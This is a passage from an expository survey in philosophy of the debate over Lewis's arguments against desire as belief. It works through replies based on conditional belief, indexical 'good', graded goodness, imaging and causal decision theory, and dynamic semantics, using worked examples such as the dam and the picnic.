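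If VAL and DES give every world the same value and average with the same credences, they agree about every proposition, and they still agree after the agent conditionalises. So a belief about value can match a desire if it is a belief about expected value. But expected value changes with the agent's credences, so "The dam has value 1/2" can be true before the agent learns a piece of news and false afterwards, even though the news has not changed the value of any world.

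### Desire as conditional belief

If there are only two levels of goodness, 0 and 1, Broome's sum has only one nonzero term. Let G be the proposition that the actual world is good. Then V(A) = C(G | A).

Huw Price proposed desire as conditional belief, the equation V(A) = C(A° | A). In the version of Lewis's argument that Hájek and Pettit report, this equation is also what remains of the desire-as-belief thesis once we drop the requirement that A° be independent of A. Price's reason for the equation, as Piller quotes him, is that we should assess a possible outcome on the hypothesis that it is actual. If learning that A is true would change how good we think A is, we should deliberate using the value A would have for us after learning it.

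In Price's example, he is the sole heir of his Aunt Agatha. He cares only about money, so he thinks that her death next year would be good if and only if she leaves him a fortune, which she will do unless there is a recession. But Agatha would hate to die in a falling market, so she will try to stay alive if there is a recession. Suppose that Price has credence 1/2 in a recession, and thinks she has a 1/3 chance of dying if there is one and a 2/3 chance if there isn't. His credence that her death would be good equals his credence that there will be no recession, which is 1/2. But her death is evidence that there is no recession. Given that she dies, his credence that her death is good is (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3, and this is also how desirable her death is for him.

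The conditional equation is also consistent with the official's answer about the dam, but Piller objects that it gives the wrong result for extreme optimists, who believe that everything that happens is good and that everything good happens. He says that if they have credence 1/2 that an event will occur, they should think it good to degree 1/2. But they are certain that the event is good given that it occurs, so the equation gives it value 1. By the same reasoning, the equation also gives value 1 to the event's not occurring. Piller regards this as an inconsistency.

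It seems the optimists ought to find both outcomes equally desirable. They are certain that all will be well either way, so neither outcome would be better news than the other. The agent in the dam example is in the same position when she learns that the council builds a dam if and only if it would be good. "Dam" and "no dam" then both have desirability 1, although her credence that the dam is good is only 1/2. The objection shows that conditional belief differs from the belief that A is good, but not that conditional belief is the wrong guide to desire.

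### Desire by necessity

The difference becomes clear when two things happen in the same world. On the conditional equation, A° is true in exactly the good worlds where A is true. So in any world where the council builds the dam and the salmon survive, "it is good that the dam is built" and "it is good that the salmon survive" are either both true or both false. But most people would say that in some of these worlds the dam was a mistake and the salmon's survival was a blessing.

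One proposition, G, can therefore replace all these propositions about particular goods, and Lewis called the resulting view Desire by Necessity. If V(A) = C(G | A) for every rational agent, with the same G, then V(G) = C(G | G) = 1 and V(not-G) = 0, whatever the agent believes. Every rational agent wants G as much as she can want anything, and her beliefs affect only what else she wants as a means to G or a sign of it. In this respect she is like the agent Hume described, except that she has no choice about her ultimate desire.

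Lewis granted that Desire by Necessity was a kind of anti-Humeanism, but he did not count it as the view he was arguing against, because his opponent says that coming to believe something good necessarily brings a desire for it. Under Desire by Necessity, the desire for G is itself necessary, so it is there from the start and no belief produces it.

*A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* treats this view and Broome's as one thesis. They have the same form, but a Humean can accept Broome's formula by letting each person's desires determine which worlds are good for her, and can't accept a G that is the same for everybody. Desire by Necessity seems to be enough for an anti-Humean who mainly wants to say that there is a right way to rank worlds and that rational desires follow it. Unlike Lewis's equation, it is also compatible with conditionalisation.

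### Whether Lewis chose the right opponent

Ruth Weintraub (2007) and Steven Daskal (2010) complain that no sensible anti-Humean would accept Lewis's equation. Bradley and Stefánsson credit Weintraub with the point that the thesis is interesting only as a claim about rational people, since everyday experience refutes it as a claim about everyone. The complaint goes further, because the equation looks wrong for rational people too.

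For example, a mother believes that it is good when her son writes to her, but he tends to write when he is in trouble. She assigns value 1 to a letter and −10 to his being in trouble. She has credence 0.1 that he is in trouble, and thinks he is 90 per cent likely to write if he is and 10 per cent likely if he isn't. If he writes, the chance that he is in trouble is 1/2, so a letter has desirability 1 − 5 = −4, while the desirability of no letter is about −0.1. She can therefore rationally dread getting a letter. An anti-Humean would say that her belief commits her to valuing letters from her son, but not to welcoming the news that one has come.

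Daskal's replacement thesis concerns absolute value instead of desirability, and he argues that it is safe from arguments like Lewis's. Bradley and Stefánsson find in both Daskal and Weintraub a related worry that how good something is should not depend on how likely it is. On the re-zeroed scale, the desirability of surviving the day falls towards 0 as survival becomes certain, but nobody thinks survival becomes less good.

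Bradley and Stefánsson answer that re-zeroing doesn't change how worlds are ranked. An objectivist who thinks the numbers themselves are basic would have to explain where they come from and how anyone could measure them.

An absolute scale would not be enough to escape Lewis's proof, which already uses a fixed scale. It would help more to tie the mother's belief to the 1 that a letter adds to a world, instead of to the −4 that averaging produces. News about her son's troubles changes the −4 but not the 1. But if she began to doubt that his letters were good, the 1 would have to fall, and step 2 of the procedure doesn't allow that.

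Campbell notes that Lewis's critics have generally accepted his argument as sound and tried to show that its implications are less severe than they seem. Keeping credences and values apart fits this approach, because it drops the equation that the argument is meant to refute.

### What evidence cannot change

The procedure can represent doubts about the good by including them in the worlds. Bradley and List did this by pairing each factual state with an evaluative one, so that a change of mind about what is good becomes a change of credence. The mother would then distinguish worlds in which letters from one's children matter from otherwise identical worlds in which they don't. Her doubts would move credence from the first group to the second. This would lower the value of "he writes", which is averaged over both groups, without changing the value of any complete world.

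The approach works only if she already had some credence that letters don't matter and already regarded her later experiences as evidence about whether they do. Otherwise, those experiences won't change her opinion about letters, because conditionalisation can only apply the connections between facts and values that were in her credences at the start.

Some apparent changes in value disappear when we describe the outcomes more fully. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of Emily, who can't decide between a red mug and a blue one and buys the red one more or less at random. Later, someone offers her £1 to swap it for the blue one, and she refuses. If the only outcomes are owning a red mug and owning a blue mug, her values must have changed. But Emily may also care about not giving up things she already owns. "Buying the blue mug" and "giving up the red mug for the blue one"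 are then different outcomes, and she could have valued them differently all along.

A fuller description doesn't always help. In another exercise from the same notes, you have to decide how many drinks to have tonight. When you are sober, you prefer one drink to none or two, but after the first drink you often prefer to have another. You can be comparing exactly the same two evenings both times, one with one drink and one with two. You knew beforehand what each would be like and that the first drink would make you want a second. You have learned nothing about either evening, yet your ranking has reversed. Since the procedure changes desires only through credences, it cannot produce this reversal.

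## Letting the content of "good" change with the agent

Hájek and Pettit keep both conditionalisation and Lewis's equation, V(A) = C(A°), but give up the assumption that A° is the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. They propose that "it is good that the dam is built" is indexical, like "it is raining here". The agent's current credences and values determine which proposition it expresses, just as the speaker's location determines which proposition "it is raining here" expresses.

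### Reversing the quantifiers

The change is easiest to see by writing out both theses in full.

Lewis: for every A there is an A° such that, for every rational agent's C and V, V(A) = C(A°).

Hájek and Pettit: for every rational agent's C and V, and for every A, there is an A° such that V(A) = C(A°).

Lewis's thesis needs a single A° that works for everyone. The indexical thesis allows a different A° for each pair of credences and values, so A° can change when an agent learns something and acquires a new pair.

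Letting the content of "good" change with the agent blocks Lewis's proofs. When the agent learns A, conditionalisation makes her credence in the old A° equal to C(A° | A). But the indexical thesis requires her desire to equal her credence in the new A°, which may be a different set of worlds, so it no longer follows that the old A° is independent of A. The shorter proof by Russell and Hawthorne fails at the same point, because it applies the thesis before and after the agent learns "A or B" and assumes that A° has not changed.

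### The dam example again

After the official tells the agent that "A or A°" is true, three cells of the table remain, with credence 1/3 each. Her desire for the dam is 1/2, so the new A° must have credence 1/2. But every proposition she can form from these cells has credence 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Hájek and Pettit foresee this difficulty. If an agent's credences take only finitely many values, which they think is plausible for any human being, the strengths of some of her desires may fall between those values.

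Giving the agent more propositions solves the problem here. Suppose she also has credences about a fair coin toss unrelated to the dam. Each of the three cells then splits into two cells with credence 1/6. Let the new A° be "A and the old A°, or not-A and the old A° and heads".

| World | Credence | Old A° | New A° |
|---|---|---|---|
| dam, good, heads | 1/6 | true | true |
| dam, good, tails | 1/6 | true | true |
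| dam, not good, heads | 1/6 | false | false |
| dam, not good, tails | 1/6 | false | false |
| no dam, would have been good, heads | 1/6 | true | true |
| no dam, would have been good, tails | 1/6 | true | false |

The new A° is true in three of the six worlds, so her credence in it is 1/2. It is true in two of the four worlds where the dam exists, so her credence in it given A is also 1/2. Belief and desire therefore match again, and independence holds. Her credence in the old A° is still 2/3, as conditionalisation requires, but the thesis no longer applies to that proposition.

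If she learns that the coin landed heads, three equally likely worlds remain and the new A° is true in two of them, so she needs another coin. A continuous quantity, such as the exact point at which a spinner stops, would always supply a proposition with the required credence. Hájek and Pettit therefore suggest that a defender could restrict the thesis to agents whose credences cover the whole interval from 0 to 1.

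The remapping looks stranger when the agent learns that the council builds the dam if and only if it would be good. Two cells remain, "dam, good" and "no dam, would not have been good", and her desire for the dam rises to 1. The new A° must then have credence 1, so it must be true in both cells. She must now be certain that "it is good that the dam is built", although she gives credence 1/2 to a world where the dam would have been a mistake by her original standard.

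### Lewis's objection that this is too easy

Lewis considered this proposal under the name "inconstancy" and was unimpressed. He argued that if A° can be chosen afresh for each agent, a suitable proposition almost trivially exists, because she only has to give some proposition the right credence. As Hájek and Pettit quote him, "It's too easy, and no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory." He saw no reason to think that a proposition chosen this way would be the proposition that A is objectively good.

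The dam example supports his point. "The coin lands heads" has credence 1/2 before and after the official's answer, and also given A. It matches her desire for the dam at least as well as the proposition in the table does, without having to change, but nobody thinks that a belief about a coin is a belief that a dam is good.

Hájek and Pettit answer with Lewis's own remark that "a trivial truth is still a truth". They also complain that Lewis has changed the question. He began by asking whether certain beliefs necessarily go with certain desires, and claimed to refute only one kind of anti-Humean. Later he demanded that goodness be objective, and suggested in a footnote that anti-Humeans really want an objective ethics.

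They have a point about objectivity, since a belief could rationally require a desire without being a belief about objective value. The charge of triviality is harder to answer. The bare claim that some proposition has the right credence could be true of an agent who has no opinions about value, only about dams and coins. To be interesting, the indexical thesis has to limit which propositions can count as "A is good", and the limit needs a reason other than making the numbers match.

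Hájek and Pettit reply that Lewis's proofs don't rule out such a thesis, and that several established theories of value already make evaluative words indexical. They don't argue that any of these theories is true.

### Theories that make "good" indexical

An early example is the view that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, which holds that someone who calls a prospect good expresses the belief that she approves of it. "It is good that the dam is built" therefore has one content when Mary says it and another when John does. James Dreier's speaker-relativism is a more recent, related view. It holds that the sentence means that the dam accords with the relevant standards, where the context determines which standards are relevant. These may be the speaker's own.

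Few philosophers openly hold either view. More are expressivists, who think that calling something good expresses approval of it instead of describing it. Hájek and Pettit argue that expressivists are committed to something very close to subjectivism. People call a thing good on purpose and by convention, so they presumably do so when they believe they approve of it. The content of that belief varies with the speaker.

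All these views face a familiar objection. If Mary reports that she approves of the dam and John reports that he does not, both reports can be true, so they haven't disagreed about any fact. Lewis had raised the same problem for Bas van Fraassen's proposal that the content of "if A, then B" varies with the speaker's credences: "Else how are disagreements about a conditional possible, or changes of mind?" Changes of mind are a problem for "good" too. If the agent called the dam good on Monday and denies it on Tuesday, she may have been right both times, so she need not take back what she said on Monday.

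Hájek and Pettit reply that people can assume they have similar minds. If so, a difference in approval is a sign that someone formed her attitude from the wrong information or in the wrong way, and is worth discussing. This is a reasonable account of many arguments, but it is less able to explain the case of the two engineers who agree on every probability about the dam but differ over electricity and salmon. If neither made a mistake in forming her attitudes, then on this account they have nothing left to disagree about, though they would probably say they still disagree.

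### "Right" and "rational"

A better case for indexicality comes from the word "right", which applies to the options open to an agent. Consequentialists hold that the right option is the one that best promotes the good, and many take this to mean the option with the highest expected goodness. Expected goodness is relative to someone's credences. If those credences are the agent's, then what is right for her depends on them, even if what is good does not.

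For example, suppose an engineer has strong evidence that a dam is about to burst, but a geologist abroad has unpublished data showing it is safe. On this view, it is right for the engineer to evacuate the valley. Frank Jackson has defended the view, and Peter Menzies and Graham Oddie have opposed it. A consequentialist could also make goodness itself depend on the agent's opinion, but Hájek and Pettit find that less plausible because most accounts allow people to be mistaken about what is good.

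The same dependence arises for people who reject consequentialism. They may hold that an agent should not act violently herself, even in a war that would end all wars, but she still has to judge which of her options will avoid violence. Similarly, a rule that she should keep her promises plausibly applies to the promises she remembers making, so it also depends on her credences. Even for someone who cares only about avoiding wrongdoing of her own, the right option is the one she expects to involve the least of it.

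Disagreement is less of a problem here. If two people value the same things but differ about what is right because their credences differ, at least one of them may lack information the other has, so each has a reason to listen to the other.

Hájek and Pettit think that "rational" is the clearest case. In the Bayesian sense, an option is rational for an agent if it maximises expected utility by her own credences and values, so the content of "this option is rational" changes when her credences or values change.

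These theories provide evaluative propositions whose contents change for independent reasons, but it is less clear that the agent's credences in those propositions would equal her desires. Suppose she is choosing between two designs for the dam, with desirabilities 0.60 and 0.59. If she knows her own credences and values and can calculate the desirabilities from them, her credence that the first design is the right one is 1 and her credence that the second is right is 0, but she wants the two almost equally.

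Moore's view has the same difficulty. Someone who knows her own mind is certain whether she approves of the dam, however mild her approval. If she is unsure, her credence that she approves reflects how well she knows herself, which need not match how much she wants the dam. For example, she could be 95 per cent confident that she is slightly in favour. Hájek and Pettit claim only that the proofs do not refute these views, which is correct but does not show that the equation is true.

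### Many levels of goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson also let the content of "good" change, but for different reasons. They reject Lewis's proof because it assumes invariance, whereas Hájek and Pettit accept it as a sound argument against a fixed A°. Bradley and Stefánsson also require goodness to come in degrees. Their example of the two friends who fall overboard counts against the indexical thesis too, because it involves one agent at one time and works whichever proposition "it is good that Ann survives" expresses.

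They start from Broome's formula, in which V(A) is the goodness the agent expects given A. On the re-zeroed scale, this formula appears to fail as soon as the agent learns something.

In the picnic example, Alder Park has desirability 5 before any news. Let G_5 be the proposition that the world is good to degree 5, which is true only in the Alder world. The agent's credence in G_5 given Alder is 1, so the formula correctly gives Alder a desirability of 5. When she learns that the picnic is in Alder Park, re-zeroing lowers Alder's desirability to 0. But her credence in G_5 given Alder is still 1, so the formula still gives 5.

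Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that "the world is good to degree i" cannot be a fixed set of worlds. They define it as a function that takes a desirability function and returns a set of worlds:

G_i(V) = the set of worlds w such that V(w) = i.

An agent who learns E then revises three things. She conditionalises her credences, she re-zeroes the desirabilities of the worlds, and she sorts the worlds into levels again using the new desirabilities. The formula becomes

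V(A) = the sum, over all degrees i, of i × C(G_i(V) | A).

In the picnic example, learning "not Cedar" lowers every desirability by 4.5.

| World | Credence before | Level before | Credence after | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.3 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Buckeye | 0.1 | 3 | 0.25 | −1.5 |
| Cedar | 0.6 | −3 | 0 | −7.5 |

The Alder world has moved from G_5 to G_0.5. The formula now gives "Alder or Buckeye" a value of 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 1.5 = 0, which is correct because the agent is already certain of that proposition.

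This need not worry someone who thinks that goodness is objective, since re-zeroing leaves the ranking of worlds unchanged. Bradley and Stefánsson compare desirability to length and temperature, whose numbers represent comparisons such as "longer than" and "warmer than". On the re-zeroed scale, "good to degree 5" in effect means 5 points better than the agent currently expects things to be, much as a climber might measure heights from where she stands.

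Bradley and Stefánsson also give an example meant to make the change of content seem natural. You think it would be very bad if the Liberal Democrats won the next British election. Then you hear their leader explain the party's policies and decide it wouldn't be so bad. Bradley and Stefánsson say that a Liberal Democrat victory has moved to a better region of the goodness levels, so the contents of the levels must have changed.

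However, your opinion of a victory could improve without any world changing its level. Suppose a victory would lead to a world with value −4 or one with value 2, and the speech lowers your credence in the bad one, given a victory, from 0.9 to 0.3. The desirability of a victory rises from −3.4 to 0.2 while both worlds keep their values. The picnic is the better example, because its levels move only when the agent resets the zero.

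### From levels of worlds to beliefs about the dam

Bradley and Stefánsson use the same idea to defend a graded version of Lewis's own thesis. Let A°_i be the proposition that A is good to degree i. The graded thesis is

V(A) = the sum, over all degrees i, of i × C(A°_i).

It would follow from Bradley and Stefánsson's version of Broome's formula if C(A°_i) always equalled C(G_i(V) | A). Lewis's results about conditionals rule out that equality for propositions with fixed contents, but Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the contents of A°_i must change too, so those results do not apply.

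Re-zeroing does not provide the change the dam example needs. With only the levels 0 and 1, A°_1 is the original A°. After the official's answer, the expected goodness of the dam is 2/3 and its desirability is 1/2. Resetting the zero changes both figures by the same amount, so they still differ by 1/6. To close the gap, the credence in A°_1 would have to become 1/2, which again requires something like the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson construct the levels of worlds explicitly, but they don't say which worlds should make "the dam is good to degree i" true.

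A graded form of Moore's view would fill the gap. Let A°_i mean "A has desirability i for me now". On the fixed scale, an agent who knows her own mind is certain that the dam has desirability 1/2 both before and after the official answers, so the sum is 1/2 both times, without a coin. If she learns that the council builds all and only the good dams, she becomes certain that the dam has desirability 1, and the sum is 1.

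This works because the belief is about the desire, and a Humean could readily accept it. Hájek and Pettit suggest that their way of resisting Lewis may be compatible with the spirit of Hume's view, since Hume presumably meant that desires are distinct from beliefs about a world that does not depend on those desires. They add that Lewis's results can be seen as supporting this core Humean position.

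### Agents who do not know their own minds

Russell and Hawthorne discuss the same remedy for their own principles. One of these, Comparative Value, ran into trouble with an agent who had already learned both A and B. If "better" means "more desirable given my present state of mind", then A is not better than B for that agent, and anyone who understands desirability can see this. This result is harmless, because before learning either she could still truly have said that A would be better news.

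But the remedy turns claims about value into claims about the agent's own state, which she may be wrong or unsure about. Russell and Hawthorne test the remedy on a revised form of Exact Value, on which someone who learns how desirable A was, given her state before learning this, should then desire A to that degree.

In their example, you are looking at either a real Rembrandt or an excellent forgery. If it is real, you can rule out that it is a forgery, but if it is a forgery, you cannot rule out that it is real. Philosophers often describe perception the same way, holding that someone with a body can rule out being a brain in a vat, but a brain in a vat cannot rule out having a body.

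Let A be a proposition that is true whether the painting is real or a forgery, for instance that the painting is yours. Suppose A is worth 15 if the painting is real and 5 if it is a forgery. The painting is in fact a forgery, but you give each possibility credence 1/2, so A has desirability 10 for you. Now you learn that A has desirability 10 for you. If the painting were real, you would have ruled out a forgery, and A would have had desirability 15. So you can infer that the painting is a forgery, and the desirability of A falls to 5.

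The graded form of Moore's view fails in this example too, even before you learn anything about your state. You give credence 1/2 to A having desirability 15 for you and 1/2 to it having desirability 10. The expected degree is 12.5, but the actual desirability is 10.

The example works only if you can fail to know what you have ruled out. Otherwise you would notice that you had not ruled out a forgery and immediately infer that the painting was one. Russell and Hawthorne cite Timothy Williamson for arguments that such ignorance is possible and Daniel Greco for the opposite view. A defender could restrict the remedy to ideal agents who always know what they have ruled out, as decision theorists often idealise in other ways. The example also doesn't refute the bare claim that some proposition has the right credence, but Lewis found that claim too easy.

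Russell and Hawthorne also question, crediting two referees, why learning your old value for something should commit you to having that value now. Suppose the agent finds a diary note recording that the dam had desirability 0.9 for her last week. If she has since read a surveyor's report on the valley, the note gives her no reason to go back to 0.9.

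## Replacing conditionalisation with another rule for credences

When evidence rules out some worlds, their credence must move to the remaining ones. In the dam example, the official's answer rules out "no dam, and it would not have been good", to which the agent had given a credence of 1/4. Conditionalisation divides that quarter among the other three cells in proportion to their existing credences, so each gains 1/12. If this way of dividing credence causes belief and desire to diverge, a different rule might keep them aligned.

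### Where the excluded quarter goes

The best-known alternative is imaging. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, compares the two rules using a picture from Bas van Fraassen. Worlds are points on a table top, and the agent's credence is mud spread over the table, thicker where she thinks the truth is more likely to lie. To conditionalise on E, she wipes away the mud outside the region E and leaves the rest where it is. To image on E, she moves the mud at each point outside E to the nearest point inside it. The nearest point is the most similar world, in the sense of similarity that many philosophers use to explain conditionals such as "if they had built the dam, the valley would have flooded".

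Imaging can favour one surviving possibility over another when the evidence gives no reason to. Suppose Cedar Park is much more like Buckeye Park than like Alder Park. When the agent in the picnic example learns "not Cedar", imaging moves all of Cedar's 0.6 to Buckeye, which rises from 0.1 to 0.7 while Alder stays at 0.3. She had thought Alder three times as likely as Buckeye, and "not Cedar" is true in both possibilities, so learning it gives her no reason to favour Buckeye.

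In the dam example, where the quarter of credence goes depends on which similarities count. It goes to "no dam, though it would have been good" if whether there is a dam matters most, and to "dam built, and not good" if whether a dam would be good matters most.

| Where the quarter goes | C(A°) | V(A) |
|---|---|---|
| shared equally, as in conditionalisation | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| all to "dam built, and good" | 3/4 | 2/3 |
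| all to "dam built, and not good" | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| all to "no dam, though it would have been good" | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Belief exceeds desire in every row. A short calculation, worked out here and not taken from Collins, covers all the other ways of dividing the quarter. Let p be the part that goes to "A and A°" and q the part that goes to "A and not-A°", with the rest going to "not-A and A°". Then

C(A°) = 3/4 − q

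V(A) = (1/4 + p) / (1/2 + p + q).

C(A°) is always the larger. The gap is smallest, at 1/12, when the whole quarter goes to the good dam.

The reason is simple. After the official's answer, the only worlds left without a dam are ones where it would have been good, so

C(A°) = C(A) × V(A) + C(not-A) × 1.

Her credence in A° is therefore an average of V(A) and 1. It is higher than V(A) as long as she gives some credence to there being no dam and some to there being a bad one. However she arrived at these credences, they are inconsistent with the desire-as-belief thesis if desirability is averaged in Jeffrey's way, so a new rule for credences could help only by preventing her from having them. For example, the rule could make her certain that the dam is going ahead when the official says yes, but his answer doesn't support that certainty.

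### Updating and supposing

Imaging is also a poor way to learn from evidence, because it can undo what the agent learned earlier. Suppose she images on "A or A°" and then hears that the council has dropped the dam. She should now be certain of A°, since at least one of the two is true and A is not. But at least a quarter of her credence was in "dam built, and not good", and imaging moves that credence to the most similar world without a dam. If the dam would not have been good in that world either, the credence goes back to "no dam, and it would not have been good", which the official had already ruled out.

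Collins does not recommend imaging for this purpose. Using Brian Skyrms's terms, he distinguishes updating, which is revising beliefs in light of new information, from supposing, which is working out what would be the case if something were true. Williams illustrates a similar contrast with a standard example. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else must have, but if Oswald hadn't shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived. Conditionalisation suits updating, and imaging suits supposing. When the agent supposes that the council had dropped the dam, she can reasonably reconsider a possibility that the official's answer ruled out, because he might then have answered differently.

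So Collins keeps conditionalisation for learning and uses imaging to measure desire. He starts from a definition that evidential and causal decision theorists can share: the value of A is the average of the values of the A-worlds, weighted by the credences that result from revising to accommodate A. If the revision is conditionalisation, this is Jeffrey's V(A). If it is imaging, it is a version of the causal measure, written U(A) here:

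U(A) = the sum, over all worlds w, of C(w) × the value of the A-world most similar to w.

### A match that survives learning

In the dam example, suppose the world most similar to "no dam, though it would have been good" is the one with a good dam, and the world most similar to "no dam, and it would not have been good" is the one with a bad dam. Then each world in the left-hand column of the table contributes its credence to U(A), and those in the right-hand column contribute nothing. So U(A) is the total credence of the left-hand column, which is C(A°), whatever the agent's credences are.

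The agent's credence in A° therefore still matches the causal value of the dam when she conditionalises on any of the news that caused trouble before. When the official answers, both figures rise from 1/2 to 2/3. When the agent instead learns that the council builds a dam if and only if it would be good, both stay at 1/2. For the agent who trusts the planners, learning that the dam is going ahead raises both from 0.5 to 0.8.

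Collins proves the general result. Suppose every world has value 1 or 0. Let G be the set of worlds with value 1, and let A° be the set of worlds whose most similar A-world is in G. Then U(A) = C(A°) for every credence function C. The proof requires the revision method to be linear, meaning that revising a mixture of two credence functions gives the same mixture of the two revised functions. Imaging is linear because where a world's credence goes depends only on that world, whereas conditionalisation is not linear because the credence each surviving world gains depends on how much the others have.

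Linearity also explains why Lewis's first proof no longer applies. Unlike V(A), which is a ratio, U(A) changes along a straight line, and with this A°, C(A°) changes along the same line. The simpler proof fails because the causal measure does not obey invariance.

However, this success depends on reading "it is good that A" as "if A were true, things would be good". When A is already true, the most similar A-world is the actual one. So, as with the conditional equation V(A) = C(A° | A), the dam cannot be a mistake in a world where the salmon's survival is a blessing. A Humean can accept this result, as she could accept that equation.

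The two-level version is still open to the objection that Bradley and Stefánsson base on the two friends overboard. Collins says the discussion could be adapted to degrees of goodness. "A is good to degree i" would then be true in the worlds whose most similar A-world has value i. The causal value of Ann's survival is an average like the one in Broome's formula, but it uses your credence that Bob would survive if Ann did, not your credence that he survives given that she does.

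### Whether desire follows news or choice

This rescues the desire-as-belief thesis only if U measures desire, and Lewis thought it didn't. In a passage Collins quotes, Lewis considers an act that would serve your ends but would also be evidence that you are predestined to some dreadful misfortune. You should perform the act, because your destiny is outside your control, but Lewis says you do not desire to, because you want good news.

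Byrne and Hájek suggest that anyone who accepts causal decision theory as an account of choice should also accept it as an account of desire. They offer two other replies to Lewis's argument. An anti-Humean could say that the refutation applies only to hyper-idealised agents, or deny that decision theory can express her view. Both of these replies preserve a form of anti-Humeanism by giving up Lewis's equation as a claim about ideally rational agents, whereas the appeal to causal decision theory is meant to keep the equation.

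Williams finds Lewis's separation of desire from choice odd, because it would allow someone to want A, all things considered, and have it entirely in her power to bring A about, yet be rational to bring about not-A. But the causal reading has an odd consequence too. Suppose you took part in Newcomb's problem yesterday and have forgotten what you chose. If you care only about money, you will probably hope you took just the one box, even if you think taking both was rational. Williams regards this as a tension for causal decision theorists.

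Collins thinks that the ordinary concept of desire may not settle the matter, since most people never need to distinguish what would be good news from what would be worth choosing. This seems right. After the official's answer, 1/2 measures how much the agent would welcome the news that the dam is going ahead. If she could press a button to have it built, without affecting whether it would be good, 2/3 would be the better guide to whether to press it. Either could reasonably be called her desire for the dam. If so, Lewis's proof shows that her belief about the dam's goodness cannot always match how welcome the news would be, but it does not rule out a match with her desire in another reasonable sense. Collins also notes the irony that Lewis, a defender of Hume, helped to found the only version of decision theory that Collins thinks can make sense of the anti-Humean position.

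### Williams's reply

Williams says his modified proof does not apply to the version of causal decision theory that uses imaging, but he rejects that version on other grounds. Other versions weight outcomes differently.

One version weights each outcome by the chance the agent expects it to have, conditional on the act. This is the version that Williams's argument about an agent who knows the chances refutes. If each of the four cells in the dam example starts with a chance of 1/4 and "A or A°" then becomes certain, the agent's credence in A° should be 2/3, but the causal value of the dam is still 1/2. The argument assumes that chances can change in this way.

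Another version uses dependency hypotheses, which are complete accounts of how things depend causally on what the agent does. She works out the ordinary conditional value of the act under each hypothesis and averages the results, weighted by her credences in the hypotheses. If she is certain of one hypothesis, her causal value is Jeffrey's V(A), and Lewis's proof applies as before.

Both arguments require an agent who knows all the relevant chances or causal facts and is still unsure whether the dam is good. A defender of the thesis could object that no such agent could exist, because a full account of what depends on the dam would include what the dam would be worth. But whether a dam is good may depend on something chancy, such as how much rain falls in the next ten years. The thesis covers every rational agent, so one such case is a problem for it.

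Williams agrees that the imaging version is consistent. If A° is "if A were true, then G", supposing A makes no difference to A°, because "if A were true, then if A were true, G" is equivalent to "if A were true, G" in Robert Stalnaker's logic of conditionals. But Williams objects that imaging gives bad advice, and illustrates this with the devil's game, in which you flip a fair coin many times. If it lands heads every time, you go to hell. Otherwise, you get two smarties. If you don't play, you get one smartie.

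On theories of conditionals that Lewis and Williams himself have defended, it can be simply true that if you flipped the coin, it would not land heads every time. Imaging then gives hell no weight, so playing has value 2, not playing has value 1, and on this rule you should play. But if there are thirty flips, so that the chance of all heads is about one in a billion, and hell is a trillion times as bad as a smartie is good, then playing has a value of about −929 when outcomes are weighted by chance. Williams adds that John Hawthorne has described more extreme cases, in which these theories make someone certain of a conditional although the corresponding chance is only 1/3. Imaging could then recommend a game that will probably end badly.

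A defender of imaging could adopt another theory of conditionals. But Williams thinks such objections are inevitable unless imaging gives the same weights as the chances, and if it does, the impossibility proof applies again. He also points out that evidential decision theorists could always have made a similar move, using imaging with ordinary "if" conditionals in place of conditional credence. He presumes few people found that attractive because conditional credence seemed the right measure there.

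Letting goodness come in degrees that already allow for chance seems to offer a way between Williams's alternatives, though it changes what "good" means. Playing the devil's game would then be good to degree −929 wherever the odds and prizes are as described, however the coin would land. On the chance version, the causal value of playing is the average of these degrees, weighted by the agent's credences. This average is linear, so the match survives when she conditionalises on evidence about the odds. But if a reliable oracle tells her that the coin would not land heads every time, she should value playing at 2, although the degree fixed by the odds is still −929. Like the Principal Principle, the match therefore needs a proviso excluding inadmissible evidence.

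### Denying that value claims have truth values

Imaging does not help preserve the principles Good News and Comparative Value. Once the agent is certain of A, supposing A does not change her credences. U(A) then equals the value of her overall situation, so A cannot be better news than that situation. Anyone who wants to keep these principles has to change how the agent updates on claims about value.

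An older expressivist reply is that "the dam is good" is neither true nor false. Philosophers had already said the same about conditionals in response to Lewis's results. Lewis answered that this does not by itself block his proofs, because they rely on the laws of probability and not on a connection between probability and truth. An expressivist would also have to forbid joining conditionals to other sentences with "and", or restrict the rule for adding the probabilities of incompatible propositions.

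Russell and Hawthorne show that neither change is enough. Their streamlined proof about conditionals, like the one against Good News, uses no such compound sentences and never adds probabilities. Conditional credence can make sense even where the ratio used to define it does not, which answers an expressivist who objects that the ratio involves "and". For example, an ideally sharp dart that lands at random on a square board has probability 0 of hitting the left edge exactly. Given that it does, the probability that it hits the upper half of the edge is still 1/2. Likewise, someone who refuses to join "the dam is good" to factual sentences can still ask how confident she should be in it when she learns new facts.

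A more radical expressivist could say that no one can learn or suppose "the dam is good", or have any credence in it. The proofs would then not apply. But neither would Good News or Lewis's equation, since they are about what should happen when someone learns this sentence or has some credence in it.

### Updating as a test

According to Russell and Hawthorne, expressivists do better to borrow from dynamic semantics, a theory in linguistics and philosophy on which the meaning of a sentence is a rule for changing a state of information. For a plain factual sentence, the rule is to eliminate the worlds where it is false. Unlike other changes, eliminations can come in any order. Russell and Hawthorne illustrate how order can matter with the example of adding eggs to a mixture before baking it, which is not the same as adding them afterwards.

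The standard example is "might". "It might be raining" is a test, which the agent passes if she hasn't ruled out rain. If she passes, her state stays the same. If she fails, she is left in the absurd state, which contains no possibilities. She can therefore accept "it might be raining" and then learn that it isn't, but she can't accept them in the reverse order.

Russell and Hawthorne treat "A is better than B" in the same way. The agent passes the test if V(A) is higher than V(B) in her current state. Comparative Value then holds automatically, because anyone who can accept the sentence already finds A more desirable. For "A is good", she passes if V(A) is higher than the desirability of her overall situation.

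This blocks the theorems because their proofs rely on swapping the order of updates. An agent who hopes for the dam can accept that it is good and then learn that it is going ahead. The proof against Good News assumes that she would reach the same state if she learned them in the reverse order. But once she knows that the dam is going ahead, V(A) equals the desirability of her overall situation, so she fails the Good News test.

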